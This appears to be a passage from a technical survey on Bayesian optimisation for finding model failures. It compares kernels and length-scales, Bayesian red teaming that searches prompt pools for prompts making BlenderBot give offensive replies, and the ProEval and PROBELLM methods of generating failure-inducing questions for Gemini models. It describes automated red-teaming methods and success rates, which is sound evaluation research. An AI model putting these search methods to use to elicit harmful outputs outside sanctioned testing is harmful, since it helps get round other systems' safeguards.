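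Casmopolitan had the highest success rate, ahead of random search and two other surrogate methods. For one image that Wan and colleagues describe in detail, it succeeded with six of the nine labels, while the other two surrogate methods succeeded with three and one. Any input that produced the wrong label counted as a success, so the search did not need to find an optimum.

The score was the log probability that the classifier assigned to the wrong label minus the log probability it assigned to the correct label, and a positive value meant failure. Unlike a pass-or-fail grade, this score showed whether an alteration had brought the classifier closer to failing, even when the query was unsuccessful. A tester who gives every refusal a score of 0 doesn't get this information.

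### Benchmarks that favour some methods

Some published results depend on quirks of the test problems. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025) reports that later work found that both COMBO and the reference-string method of Deshwal and colleagues had benefited from special structure in their benchmarks. For example, the best input may have the same value for every variable, and a method that happens to favour such inputs will look better than it is.

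In *MOCA-HESP*, Ngo, Ha and colleagues (2025) guard against this by including versions of two benchmarks with the options relabelled at random, which moves the optimum. Their method works on top of an existing search program. It converts each option to a number, maintains a normal distribution over the resulting vectors, and restricts that program's search to an ellipsoid around the distribution's centre. After each batch of queries, it shifts and reshapes the distribution towards better inputs.

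They ran ten trials on each of nine problems with 11 to 125 variables, using 200 to 800 evaluations. The addition improved standard Bayesian optimisation on all nine problems, Casmopolitan on seven, and a newer method called Bounce on six. In this study, Bounce used expected improvement and the other two programs used Thompson sampling. The addition did not improve Bounce on antibody design, the problem most like text, where an input is a string of 11 letters, each standing for one of 20 amino acids.

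Using standard Bayesian optimisation internally, the method found the known optimum of a discretised Ackley function, which has about 7 × 10²⁰ possible inputs, within 400 evaluations. Apart from small local dips, this function slopes towards its optimum from every side, and the optimum is at the middle value of every variable. Ngo and colleagues report this success only for the original function, not for the version with a shifted optimum.

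The best encoding of options as numbers varied between problems. Numbering the options in a fixed order worked well on a MAXSAT problem with 125 variables but poorly on antibody design, while using the average score observed with each option had the opposite results. Ngo and colleagues therefore let the program learn which encoding to use during the run.

Average scores would be hard to use for prompts. With 50,000 possible tokens at each of 20 positions, there are a million averages to estimate, and 500 queries can provide data on at most 10,000 of them.

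The choice among kernels that count matches seems to matter less. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025) proves that the kernels in COMBO and Casmopolitan both amount to a Gaussian kernel on one-hot vectors, which have a 1 for each option the input uses and a 0 for every other option. Each mismatched variable adds 2 to the squared distance between two vectors, which multiplies the Gaussian kernel's value by a fixed factor below 1. The kernel of Wan and colleagues changes in the same way. On five problems, kernels of this family gave nearly identical results.

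This makes the tied results of Casmopolitan and COMBO less surprising. It also suggests that when Casmopolitan's kernel beat one-hot encoding, the gain came largely from other differences, such as how each program fitted its length-scales or searched for the next query.

### Plain Gaussian processes with hundreds of variables

In 2024, Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi reported that expected improvement with a standard Gaussian process could compete with specialised methods on problems with up to 6,392 variables, using about 1,000 evaluations. Their main change was to favour length-scales that grow in proportion to the square root of the number of variables. Researchers had long believed that ordinary Bayesian optimisation stops working beyond about 20 variables.

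Two random points in a d-dimensional unit cube are typically about √(d/6) apart. With a Gaussian kernel and a length-scale of 0.5, the correlation between the scores at two such points is about 0.5 for d = 2 but only 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ for d = 100. For d = 100, a query at one point therefore gives the surrogate almost no information about the score at the other. Increasing the length-scale to 5 raises this correlation to about 0.7.

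Papenmeier and colleagues show that short length-scales also stop the software from searching effectively. The software fits length-scales by following the slope of the likelihood, but in high dimensions that slope can be so close to zero that the length-scales stay at their starting values. Expected improvement becomes equally flat, so the software cannot follow its slope to a better candidate. On problems with 888 and 6,392 variables, a version with a short fixed starting length-scale behaved like random search. A starting value of √d/10, where d is the number of variables, solved the fitting problem.

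The successful programs also search locally. Many generate candidates by changing about 20 variables of the best inputs found so far. Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that, with around 1,000 variables, this local search produces the good results, rather than an accurate surrogate.

Some standard benchmarks are also easier than their size suggests. On a car-design problem with 124 variables, the best inputs usually set about 93 of them to one end of their range. A search can learn these settings quickly and use most of its evaluations on the other 31. A genetics benchmark with 180 variables similarly left about 69 to search.

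Expected improvement can fail on a hard function even in two dimensions. Papenmeier and colleagues drew a function from a Gaussian process with a length-scale of 0.025 and gave the search the correct kernel. After 100 queries, the search had stayed in a few areas and missed the global optimum. Each side of the unit square is 40 length-scales long, so the square contains about 1,600 patches that the search would have to explore almost separately.

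### Linear surrogates and shared length-scales

Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, used an even simpler surrogate, linear regression, on problems with 60 to 6,392 variables and a budget of 1,000 evaluations. An ordinary linear model performs badly because its expected improvement is always highest at the edge of the domain, often in a corner. When they mapped the inputs onto a sphere before fitting the model, it matched the best existing methods.

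Wycoff proved that maximising expected improvement is hard for this surrogate, which also has too few coefficients for the finite-set guarantee to apply. The surrogate's success shows that a method can do well in these tests without a guarantee of finding the optimum.

Doumont and colleagues give one possible explanation for the good results. On evenly spread test points, the Gaussian kernel usually predicted scores better than the linear models did. On points chosen by a search, all the models predicted about equally well. Expected improvement tends to choose points close together, and a linear model may be a good approximation over short distances. Doumont and colleagues still regard the reason for the good results as an open question, and they call true global optimisation "all but impossible" when the number of evaluations is similar to the number of variables.

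*Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (Tang, Muthyala and Paulson, 2026) simplifies the surrogate in another way, by fitting one length-scale for all variables. When each variable has its own length-scale, the likelihood depends on the length-scales only through the distances between pairs of tested inputs. Ten queries give 45 pairs, so with more than 45 variables, some changes to the length-scales leave the likelihood unchanged. Those changes can still alter the predictions for untested inputs, and therefore the next query.

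On functions with 100 variables and 1,000 evaluations, a shared length-scale usually gave better results than separate ones, even when the true length-scales differed between variables. Separate length-scales did better when the true ones could differ by a factor of up to 199. On six more realistic problems, the shared length-scale gave clear gains on three, while results on one slightly favored separate length-scales. Tang and colleagues do not prove any improvement in regret.

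The same counting applies to prompt embeddings. With 768 coordinates, a tester needs at least 40 queries before pairs of queries outnumber length-scales, and many length-scales may remain poorly determined long after that. A tester with a few dozen scores therefore has good reason to fit a single length-scale for all coordinates.

Local search may not work as well on prompts, however, because it needs a starting point from which small changes raise the score. If every prompt near the best one scores 0, the surrogate cannot guide the search. None of these experiments used prompts, so they cannot show how often suitable starting points exist. A tester who already has one failing prompt can get a rough idea by making 50 small edits to it and scoring each one. If most of the edited prompts still score well above 0, local search has a wide region to aim for, but if nearly all score 0, the failure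 is close to the isolated kind, which no surrogate helps find.

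## Bayesian red teaming: expected improvement on pools of text

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before its users do. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes Bayesian red teaming, a method that uses expected improvement to red-team language models, choosing queries from pools of up to a million prompts.

Their main target was BlenderBot-3B, a chatbot with three billion parameters. That model and the others they tested are long superseded, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current models. The study is still useful because it compares expected improvement with simpler ways of choosing prompts from the same pools.

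### Scores and pools

The failures were offensive replies. Lee and colleagues joined each prompt to BlenderBot's reply and ran the combined text through a classifier that detects offensive dialogue. The failure score f(x) is the classifier's output on a scale from −1 to 1, and a prompt counts as a failure if it scores above 0. BlenderBot always picked the most probable next token, so a given prompt always produced the same reply and score.

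Each search began with 50 random prompts. In a pool where 0.8% of prompts fail, there is a 67% chance that none of the 50 fails. Even then, the surrogate can learn from the graded scores, as it did in the image-classifier experiment.

The language model Bloom wrote the largest pool, a million questions to ask someone. Another model, OPT-66B, wrote a pool of 500,000. Three smaller pools came from existing dialogue collections: ConvAI2 (116,000 prompts), Empathetic Dialogues (63,000) and Bot Adversarial Dialogue, or BAD (63,000).

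### A penalty for similarity and a capped incumbent

Lee and colleagues looked for many failing prompts rather than the single worst one. They wanted as many as possible from a fixed number of queries, while keeping the similarity among them below a limit. They measured similarity with Self-BLEU, which compares each text with the others by the words and pairs of adjacent words they share.

To use expected improvement for this goal, they replaced the limit with a penalty. After n queries, the objective is

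Lₙ(x) = f(x) − λgₙ(x),

where gₙ(x) measures how similar x is to the failing prompts found so far. The tester can compute gₙ(x) without running the chatbot, so only f needs a surrogate. The penalised score at an untested prompt has mean m(x) − λgₙ(x) and standard deviation s(x), and the usual formula gives its expected improvement. During the run, the program raises λ when the failing prompts are too similar and lowers it when they are more varied than required.

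The incumbent is also different. It counts every failure as if it had scored exactly 0, the failure threshold:

b = the highest value of min(f(xᵢ), 0) − λgₙ(xᵢ) among the tested prompts.

Suppose λ = 0.3, similarity runs from 0 to 1, and the best prompt so far scored 0.90 with a similarity of 0.50. Its penalised score is 0.75, but the cap reduces the incumbent to −0.15. A new prompt has a predicted score of 0.20, a standard deviation of 0.20 and a similarity of 0.30, so its penalised mean is 0.11. Its expected improvement is about 0.27 with the cap and 0.00004 without it.

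The cap therefore lets the search keep looking for mild failures after it has found a severe one, which ordinary expected improvement does not do. But it also leaves a tested failure with a positive expected improvement, about 0.90 in this example, even when its score is known exactly. The search would otherwise query the same prompt repeatedly, so the program removes tested prompts from the list of candidates.

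The Self-BLEU penalty is a crude way to find different flaws, because it would count two paraphrases that share few words as varied even if they expose the same flaw.

### The surrogate and the choice of queries

An encoder turns each prompt into a vector of 768 numbers. Hugging Face's *SentenceTransformer based on sentence-transformers/all-distilroberta-v1* lists the same size for a fine-tuned version of this encoder. The surrogate is a Gaussian process on the prompt vectors, with a Matérn kernel and a separate length-scale for each coordinate.

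The software library BoTorch supplied the surrogate. Its older default settings fix ν at 2.5 and use a length-scale prior with a mean of 0.5. If the prompt vectors have length 1, a length-scale of 0.5 gives two unrelated prompts (perpendicular vectors) a correlation of about 0.04, and two close ones (a cosine similarity of 0.8) about 0.38. This is a reasonable starting point for a search, although 0.5 would be far too short for points spread through a 768-dimensional cube. BoTorch has since adopted default priors that scale with the number of dimensions.

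The time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of scores, so fitting 20,000 scores would take about 8,000 times as long as fitting 1,000. Lee and colleagues therefore never fit more than 1,000, which is 5% of the scores collected by the end of a run. To choose which scores to fit, the program starts with a random tested prompt and repeatedly adds the tested prompt least similar to those already chosen.

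The program chooses prompts in batches of ten. It ranks the untested prompts in the pool by expected improvement, keeps the top 200, and takes the highest-ranked one. It adds nine others from the 200, favouring prompts whose scores are uncertain and only weakly correlated with one another. After running the batch, it refits the surrogate. A run of 20,000 queries on the ConvAI2 pool took three hours on a single graphics processor.

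Another version of the method also edits the prompts, replacing up to three words in each. It uses one surrogate to predict which pool prompts are most worth editing and another to predict the scores of the edited prompts. It took 13 hours on the same pool.

### Results after 20,000 queries

The table gives the percentage of queries that made BlenderBot fail. The last column is an estimate of the highest percentage any search could achieve without editing, based on the failure rate of random prompts and the size of the pool.

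| Pool | Random choice | Expected improvement (EI) | Ranking by prompt offensiveness | EI with offensiveness score | EI with editing | Maximum without editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | 0.8 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 12.4 | 39.1 | 40 |
| OPT-66B | 4.2 | 11.4 | 41.5 | 52.5 | 70.8 | 100 |
| ConvAI2 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 44.0 | 6.4 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 41.3 | 8.8 |
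| BAD | 25.2 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 57.5 | 65.2 | 79 |

In the Bloom pool, 0.8% of randomly chosen prompts caused failures, which implies about 8,000 failing prompts in the pool of a million. Expected improvement queried 2% of the pool and found about 2,060 of them, roughly a quarter. Random choice found about 160 with the same number of queries.

The percentages on some smaller pools are low partly because those pools contain few failures. ConvAI2 contained about 1,280 failing prompts, and expected improvement found about 860 of them after querying 17% of the pool. On the OPT-66B pool, by contrast, it found only about 2,280 of an estimated 21,000.

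These results are averages over three runs. For plain expected improvement, the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.15 percentage points on four pools and 1.44 on the OPT-66B pool. The repeated runs measure the effect of random choices within a search, but not how much the results would change with another pool or chatbot.

The failing prompts were also slightly more varied than those from random choice, with a Self-BLEU of 50.8 against 51.6 on the Bloom pool. This is largely because Lee and colleagues set the similarity limit just below the figure for random choice.

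They also compared the method with a language model fine-tuned to write failing prompts, an approach Perez and others introduced in 2022. The fine-tuned model reached 12.0% on the Bloom pool, a little more than plain expected improvement, but training it required the chatbot's replies to all million prompts. The editing version did better on every pool without those extra queries.

### Ranking prompts with a cheap classifier

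A tester can also run the offensiveness classifier on the prompts alone, which takes far less computation than running the chatbot, and then query the chatbot with the 20,000 prompts rated most offensive. This method needs no surrogate, and it beat plain expected improvement on three of the five pools. The largest gap was on the OPT-66B pool, where this method reached 41.5% and plain expected improvement reached 11.4%.

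The tester can combine the two methods by adding each prompt's offensiveness score to its vector as one more coordinate. Expected improvement then reached 52.5% on the OPT-66B pool and did at least as well as ranking on every pool, though it gained almost nothing on ConvAI2 and BAD.

Ranking works well when offensive prompts tend to produce high failure scores. The correlation between prompt offensiveness and failure score was 0.46 on the OPT-66B pool but only 0.24 on the Bloom pool, where plain expected improvement did better than ranking. Part of this correlation may come from the scoring, because the classifier judges the prompt and reply together, so an offensive prompt can raise the score of a mild reply.

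A separate test on stored outputs of GPT-3 avoided this overlap by scoring only the model's continuation of each prompt. With 10,000 queries, ranking found toxic continuations in 24.0% of cases, compared with 34.1% for random choice and 50.6% for expected improvement. Adding the prompt's toxicity score to expected improvement raised its rate to 59.1%. The model, pool and classifier also differed, so the scoring may not fully explain the results.

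Plain expected improvement also did much better on the OPT-66B pool against another chatbot, GODEL-large, where it reached 40.8%, compared with 44.9% for ranking and 5.9% for random choice. It is not clear why BlenderBot gave such a different result. On Friend chat, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, plain expected improvement reached 40.4% after 5,000 queries, ranking reached 40.8%, and the combination reached 52.5%.

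### Inoffensive prompts

Lee and colleagues repeated the search after removing every prompt that the classifier labeled offensive, because a chatbot that is offensive without provocation is more surprising than one that answers an insult with an insult. They did not report results for plain expected improvement in this test.

| Filtered pool | Random choice | Ranking | EI with offensiveness score | EI with offensiveness score and editing |
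|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | 0.6 | 3.1 | 6.4 | 15.6 |
| ConvAI2 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 21.2 |

Expected improvement found twice as many failures as ranking did on the filtered Bloom pool, but no more than ranking did on ConvAI2. The version in the last column had reached 41.2% and 45.0% before filtering, so much of its earlier success probably came from prompts that were themselves offensive.

### Errors in the failure score

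The search maximises the classifier's score, so it may find prompts on which the classifier is wrong. To check, Lee and colleagues randomly sampled 500 queries from the editing version's run on ConvAI2, had three people judge each exchange, and took the majority judgement.

The classifier marked 224 of the 500 exchanges as failures, and the human judges agreed on 131 of those, or 58.5%. The judges also found 55 exchanges offensive that the classifier had passed. Counting only the failures that both identified lowers the editing version's success rate from about 45% to 26%.

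The two competing methods that Lee and colleagues checked did worse, with agreement on 38.2% and 28.1% of the classifier's failures. Classifier errors alone therefore do not explain the editing version's advantage. But the check did not include plain expected improvement or the Bloom pool, so an unknown share of the 2,060 failures found in that pool may be false alarms.

### The method and the convergence assumptions

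The table compares the pool version of the method with the seven assumptions behind the convergence proofs.

| Assumption | Bayesian red teaming on a pool |
|---|---|
| 1. The inputs form a compact set | Holds, because the pool is finite |
| 2. The score is continuous and suits the kernel | Holds for f if no two prompts share a vector, but the objective changes during the run |
| 3. The kernel is fixed | Fails, because the program refits it after every batch |
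| 4. The kernel has the no-empty-ball property | Holds for the Matérn kernel, but the surrogate uses only 1,000 scores |
| 5. Queries return exact scores | Holds for BlenderBot |
| 6. Each query maximises expected improvement | Holds for one query in ten |
| 7. The number of queries is unlimited | Fails, with 20,000 queries for up to a million prompts |

The convergence theorems concern the maximum of a single fixed function. In Bayesian red teaming, λ and gₙ change as failures accumulate, so the prompt with the highest penalised score may change even though f does not. Simple regret would have to be measured against a maximum that changes during the search, and the theorems give no convergence rate for that case.

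Capping the incumbent also breaks a step in Vazquez and Bect's proof that requires the incumbent to be at least as high as every observed score. If queries cluster around a prompt that scores 0.9, the capped incumbent is at most 0, so expected improvement near that prompt need not tend to zero. The search may stay in that region and collect similar failures unless the penalty makes it move elsewhere.

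Refitting the kernel raises the problem Bull identified, in which the estimated scale σ̂ shrinks until the search stops sampling whole regions. BoTorch's older defaults include a prior on σ², but it does little to prevent this, since for a noiseless surrogate with fixed length-scales it only changes the estimate from Q/n to about Q/(n − 2). The limit of 1,000 scores eventually stops the shrinkage, but by then the constant in Bull's bound can exceed 10²²⁰.

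The proofs also require the surrogate's uncertainty to fall to zero for inputs close to earlier queries, but it can rise again when the program discards scores from that area. The surrogate assumes noise with a variance of at least 0.0001, even though BlenderBot's scores are exact, so with at most 1,000 scores its uncertainty can't reach zero anywhere.

Choosing prompts in batches does less harm. Bect and colleagues show that, when f is drawn from the prior, the search converges if it comes close to the highest expected improvement infinitely often, even if it doesn't at every query. The best prompt in each batch would therefore be enough if the other assumptions held. The same reasoning applies to Vazquez and Bect's proof, because the queries that exactly maximize expected improvement form an infinite sequence in a compact domain by themselves.

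The editing version doesn't meet even this weaker condition, because its edits come from a local search that changes one word at a time.

### Guarantees inside and outside the pool

One guarantee still holds for the pool version despite all these departures. The program never queries the same prompt twice, so by the finite-set argument it would eventually test the whole pool and find every prompt that the classifier marks as a failure.

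The guarantee applies only once the pool is exhausted. After 20,000 queries on the Bloom pool, about 5,900 failing prompts remained, or one in 165 untested prompts. A tester who then chose prompts at random would still find failures regularly.

The editing version has no such guarantee in practice. Its published algorithm excludes tested prompts when choosing what to edit, but has no stated rule excluding them from the edited results. Even without repeats, there are far too many edited prompts to test. A ten-word prompt with 40 possible replacements for each word has about 7.7 million versions with exactly three words changed.

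No guarantee covers prompts outside the pool, and the ConvAI2 results suggest that testing only the pool can miss many failures. The ConvAI2 pool contained only about 1,280 failing prompts, but the editing version recorded about 8,800 failures. At the 58.5% agreement rate from the human check, about 5,100 of those were genuine. Unless most of them were repeats, a tester who ran every prompt in the pool would still have missed thousands of failures that differ from a pool prompt by three words or fewer.

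## Failure discovery on recent models

The surrogate in Bayesian red teaming learns only from the tested chatbot's own scores, so each search starts with almost no information. But most new models are released after many older ones have been run on the same tests. *ProEval*, which Google DeepMind published in April 2026, fits its surrogate to those older results before the first query. It also replaces expected improvement with a rule suited to finding many failures.

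### A prior learned from other models

When several models get a question wrong, the next model often does too. Suppose N source models have answered every question in a pool, and each answer is scored 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. In the simplest version of *ProEval*, the prior mean for a question is the share of source models that failed it. The prior covariance of two questions is the sample covariance of their scores across the source models.

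For example, suppose that the first two of five source models failed questions A and B, and the last two failed question C. All three questions have a prior mean of 0.4, and the covariance is 0.3 between A and B and −0.2 between A and C. If the new model fails A and the noise variance is 0.1, the predicted score rises to 0.85 for B and falls to 0.10 for C.

This is a linear kernel with one feature per source model, so it has the weakness of all kernels with too few features. A question that every source model answered correctly has a prior mean and variance of zero. The surrogate therefore predicts with certainty that the new model will also answer it correctly, and no later score can change that prediction. This prior can't help find failures that first appear in the newest model.

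If the source models haven't answered the same questions, the tester can compare the questions' embeddings with a Matérn kernel instead. The embeddings can be the encoder's vectors themselves or the output of a small neural network applied to them, tuned to maximize the likelihood of the source models' scores. The failure-discovery experiments use these text-based priors. Since the tuning happens before the search, the kernel can stay fixed during the search, as the convergence proofs require. The tuning also doesn't depend on the new model's first scores, which may all be zero.

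### Testing the most uncertain of the likely failures

Let θ be the failure threshold. *ProEval* rates each input by

a(x) = s²(x) if m(x) + βs(x) ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise,

and picks the input with the highest rating. At β = 0, the condition admits only inputs that the surrogate considers at least 50% likely to fail, and the search tests the most uncertain of them. A negative β demands more confidence, while a positive β admits less likely failures.

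Expected improvement would favour different inputs. With pass-or-fail scores, the first failure raises the best score so far to 1, the maximum. Expected improvement stays positive because the surrogate's normal distribution still puts some probability above 1, but it mostly measures the surrogate's uncertainty. The following example uses a threshold of 0.5.

| Question | Predicted mean | Standard deviation | Chance of reaching 0.5 | Expected improvement over 1 | Rating at β = 0 |
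|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 69% | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 57% | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.60 | 31% | 0.025 | 0 |

Expected improvement selects C, which will probably pass. The new rule selects B, because its outcome is less certain than A's and it is still likely to fail. Expected improvement would also select B if the incumbent were capped at the threshold, as in Bayesian red teaming. B's expected improvement would then be 0.146, compared with 0.140 for A and 0.119 for C. So the capped version might do as well as the new rule, but *ProEval* doesn't compare its method with either form of expected improvement.

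Choosing uncertain inputs should also spread the queries out, since each result lowers the uncertainty about similar inputs. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) describes an earlier tool, STELLAR, that has no incentive to spread its queries out. STELLAR rewards only failures, so its search concentrates where it has already found the most failures and exposes a narrow range of problems.

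### Failures that the rule never tests

If the kernel is strictly positive definite, expected improvement is positive at every untested prompt, so the search eventually tests every prompt in a finite pool. The new rule can rate an untested prompt zero. Suppose β = 0 and some prompt would score 1, but its predicted score stays below θ throughout the search. Its rating is then always zero, however uncertain the prediction is, and any prompt that meets the condition ranks above it.

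This happens, for instance, if the prompt's score is uncorrelated with the scores of the tested prompts. Its predicted score then never moves from the prior mean, perhaps 0.10. If the surrogate allows for noise, tested failures can keep meeting the condition, so the program has to remove them from the candidates. After that, there may be no prompts left that meet the condition. All ratings are then zero, and the rule gives no reason to test one prompt over another or to continue testing.

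A positive β helps only partly. If the threshold is 0.5, a prompt with a predicted mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.30 meets the condition when β is at least 1.33. After the search has tested similar harmless prompts, the standard deviation may fall to 0.10, and β would have to be at least 4. Under the prior built from other models' scores, a question that no source model failed has a standard deviation of zero, so no value of β is large enough.

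The tester can restore the guarantee by removing prompts from the pool after testing them and, whenever no remaining prompt meets the condition, testing the one with the highest predicted score. The search then eventually tests every prompt in the pool, although it may reach the missed failures last.

### New questions written from likely failures

A pool may also lack the failures that matter, so *ProEval* has two extensions in which a language model writes new test questions. In the simpler one, the surrogate picks the pool questions with the highest ratings. The language model receives three to five of them as examples of likely failures and writes a new question with the same pattern of reasoning.

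The new questions tend to resemble their examples too closely. If the examples are about counting apples, so are the new questions. The other extension therefore assigns each new question a topic, which need not match the examples. A clustering program first sorts the pool into topics. A rule called UCB1 then picks the topic with the highest value of

(failures found / times chosen) + √(2 log n / times chosen),

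where n is the number of choices so far. After 50 choices, a topic with 4 failures in 10 tests has a value of 1.28, and a topic with no failures in 2 tests has a value of 1.98. The rule picks the second topic because two tests say little about it.

### Results for Gemini 2.5 Flash

The main experiment searched for questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google has since replaced, would answer wrongly. Gemini 3 Pro wrote new questions modeled on two benchmarks, StrategyQA and GSM8K. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several unstated reasoning steps, and GSM8K has grade-school math problems. Each run had 100 queries.

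In the table, "first" is the average number of queries up to the first failure. The diversity score combines how evenly the questions cover topics with how different their vectors are. As defined, it can't exceed 0.75.

| Source of questions | StrategyQA: failures | First | Diversity | GSM8K: failures | First | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, random choice | 17.3% | 9.3 | 0.59 | 7.0% | 11.7 | 0.59 |
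| Pool, surrogate | 48.0% | 3.0 | 0.54 | 30.0% | 4.0 | 0.55 |
| Pool, surrogate with tuned vectors | 46.0% | 4.0 | 0.51 | 28.0% | 4.0 | 0.58 |
| Written without guidance | 30.3% | 3.7 | 0.64 | 7.3% | 27.0 | 0.69 |
| Written on random topics | 20.0% | 4.3 | 0.71 | 5.3% | 17.3 | 0.73 |
| Written from random examples | 22.3% | 4.3 | 0.74 | 6.3% | 27.3 | 0.75 |
| Written from likely failures | 40.3% | 3.0 | 0.71 | 27.7% | 4.3 | 0.73 |
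| The same, tuned vectors | 33.0% | 2.0 | 0.73 | 20.7% | 7.7 | 0.72 |
| Written from likely failures, with UCB1 topics | 26.0% | 4.3 | 0.74 | 31.3% | 3.3 | 0.73 |
| The same, tuned vectors | 33.0% | 4.7 | 0.73 | 20.7% | 6.7 | 0.73 |

The surrogate clearly helps when choosing from a pool. It found nearly three times as many failures as random choice on StrategyQA and over four times as many on GSM8K, with slightly lower diversity. Tuning the vectors on other models' scores brought no clear benefit and lowered the failure rate in most comparisons.

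For newly written questions, the benefit is large on GSM8K but uncertain on StrategyQA. On StrategyQA, questions written without guidance made the model fail 30.3% of the time, more often than questions from the topic-based method with untuned vectors. *ProEval* describes ten runs per method, yet every average failure rate and first-failure count ends in .0, .3 or .7, as averages of whole numbers over three runs would. With 300 queries per method, chance could easily produce a gap of four percentage points.

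The comparison with random examples is meant to isolate the surrogate's contribution. On StrategyQA, replacing random examples with likely failures raised the failure rate from 22.3% to 40.3%. On GSM8K, the rate rose more, from 6.3% to 27.7%, but part of that gain may come from the instructions, because only the surrogate's version told the language model to copy the reasoning pattern of the hard examples.

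Guided questions also found failures more often than unguided ones in other models. They produced failures in 15% to 21% of queries to GPT-5, compared with 5.1% on StrategyQA and 3.2% on GSM8K for unguided questions. Unguided StrategyQA questions produced failures in 20.5% of queries to Gemma 3 27B but 30.3% of queries to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is the stronger model. The 30.3% may therefore be partly due to chance or faulty questions.

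### Faulty test questions

A generated question counts as a failure if the target's answer differs from the generator's, so a mistake by the generator can look like a failure of the target. Four *ProEval* co-authors checked 80 generated questions and found that the generator, Gemini 3 Pro, had answered 72 correctly. On five of the other eight, the target, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave the same wrong answer and so passed. On two it gave a different wrong answer, and on one it gave the right answer with flawed reasoning. *ProEval* concludes that its failure rates are lower bounds.

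That conclusion seems too strong, because the check covered a sample of all questions, and faulty questions are probably more common among the recorded failures. Two of the paper's five example mathematics failures have no consistent answer. In one, an age puzzle, one condition makes a person 25½ years old and another makes the same person 13⅓. In the other, a contestant answers 15 questions with three times as many right as wrong, which is impossible with whole numbers. A tester would need to check the recorded failures for faulty questions before counting them.

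### Estimating the average failure rate

*ProEval* uses the same surrogate to estimate the average score over a benchmark with Bayesian quadrature, which averages the predicted scores of all M questions, tested or not. Averaging only the scores from a failure search would overstate the failure rate.

The queries for this purpose follow a different rule. Write kₙ(x, x′) for the covariance that remains between two questions after n queries. A query at x, with noise variance λ, reduces the covariance between x′ and x″ by kₙ(x′, x)kₙ(x, x″)/(kₙ(x, x) + λ). Averaging over all pairs of questions shows that the variance of the estimate falls by

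c(x)² / (kₙ(x, x) + λ),

where c(x) is the average covariance between x and all M questions. The best query is therefore one that carries information about many others. In a benchmark of 100 questions with λ = 0.01, suppose question A has a variance of 0.25 and no correlation with the rest, and question B has a variance of 0.16 and a covariance of 0.10 with 50 others. Testing B reduces the variance of the estimate about 650 times as much as testing A.

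On four benchmarks, the baselines needed 8 to 65 times as many queries as the version based on other models' scores to come within one percentage point of the true average for Gemini 2.5 Flash. That version often needed only one or two queries, so most of its accuracy must have come from the source models. A tester couldn't use the one-point threshold to decide when to stop, because checking it requires knowing the true average.

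The results at a fixed budget are easier to use. When 1% of each of nine benchmarks was tested, the estimates were off by 0.2 to 6.7 percentage points, compared with 4.0 to 10.8 for random sampling. Without results from earlier models, a version based on question text beat random sampling on six of the nine.

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reports a smaller gain from a surrogate that doesn't use other models' past scores. With this surrogate, the median error was 32% below that of random testing, for budgets of up to 400 labels. Random sampling's error falls in proportion to the square root of the number of queries, so random testing would need about twice as many queries to match this.

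*ProEval* also proves a theorem about its estimate. It assumes that the new model's scores and those of the N source models are draws from the same Gaussian process, with normal noise, on the same M questions. The estimate then has no bias from learning the prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, it also differs from the estimate that the true prior would give by at most a√(κ + λ), where κ bounds the prior variance and

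a² = 4M[t + 1 + 2√(t log(4M/δ)) + 2 log(4M/δ) − 2/N] / [(N − t − 2)δ]

after t queries. The theorem requires N to be much larger than t, and the bound is informative only if N is also large compared with M. For the 1,319 GSM8K questions and 13 queries, the formula needs more than 15 source models to be defined at all, and the experiments had at most 15. With δ = 0.05 and κ + λ = 0.25, the bound doesn't fall to 0.1 until there are about 160 million source models. The good results therefore rest on the experiments and not on the theorem.

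### Poorly matched source models

The estimate depends heavily on how closely the source models resemble the new one. On GSM8K, some pairs of source models gave errors up to 100 times as large as the best pair's. The method can also do worse than random sampling. For Gemma 3 12B, which is older and smaller than most of the other models, the method's GSM8K estimate was off by 30 percentage points, compared with 6 for random sampling with the same budget.

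To prevent this, *ProEval* groups models by their answers on other benchmarks and learns the prior only from the new model's group. It gives no estimate if that group contains fewer than three source models. In a test of 78 combinations of model and benchmark, it abstained 17 times, and the mean error on the rest was 2.7 percentage points. Without abstention, the mean error was 3.9 points. However, learning the prior from all the other models gave a mean error of 2.8 points with no abstentions, so the grouping adds little on average.

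The safeguard also needs the new model's results on other benchmarks, and it can detect only differences that appear in those results. A model that behaves like its predecessors on mathematics might still have a new kind of safety failure.

### Tree search without a surrogate

A tester can also use earlier results to choose later tests without a Gaussian process. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds a tree in which each node is a tested question and its children are new questions that a language model wrote from it. The program counts each node's children and how many of them made the target fail. It moves down the tree by a rule much like UCB1, which favours nodes with a high failure rate or few tests.

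The search alternates between two ways of writing questions. One makes small changes to an existing question, such as replacing a name, to see whether a failure recurs. The other shows the language model a representative sample of the questions so far and asks for a different topic. To avoid faulty questions, the language model can look up facts on the web and run short programs to determine the right answer.

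This method needs no kernel, so the tester doesn't have to decide in advance which questions are similar. However, the program can't apply a result from one branch to a similar question in another. A Gaussian process with a suitable kernel would share that information.

When GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, 38% to 54% of them made Gemini 2.5 Flash fail, depending on which of five benchmarks supplied the starting questions. These rates are higher than most in the earlier table, but the benchmarks, the writer and the grading all differed. On the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, the method reached 71% to 90%, compared with 38% to 67% for AutoDetect and 35% to 46% for PAIR, two earlier automated methods. Huang and colleagues don't compare it with a surrogate-based search, so it is unclear whether a Gaussian process would have improved the results.

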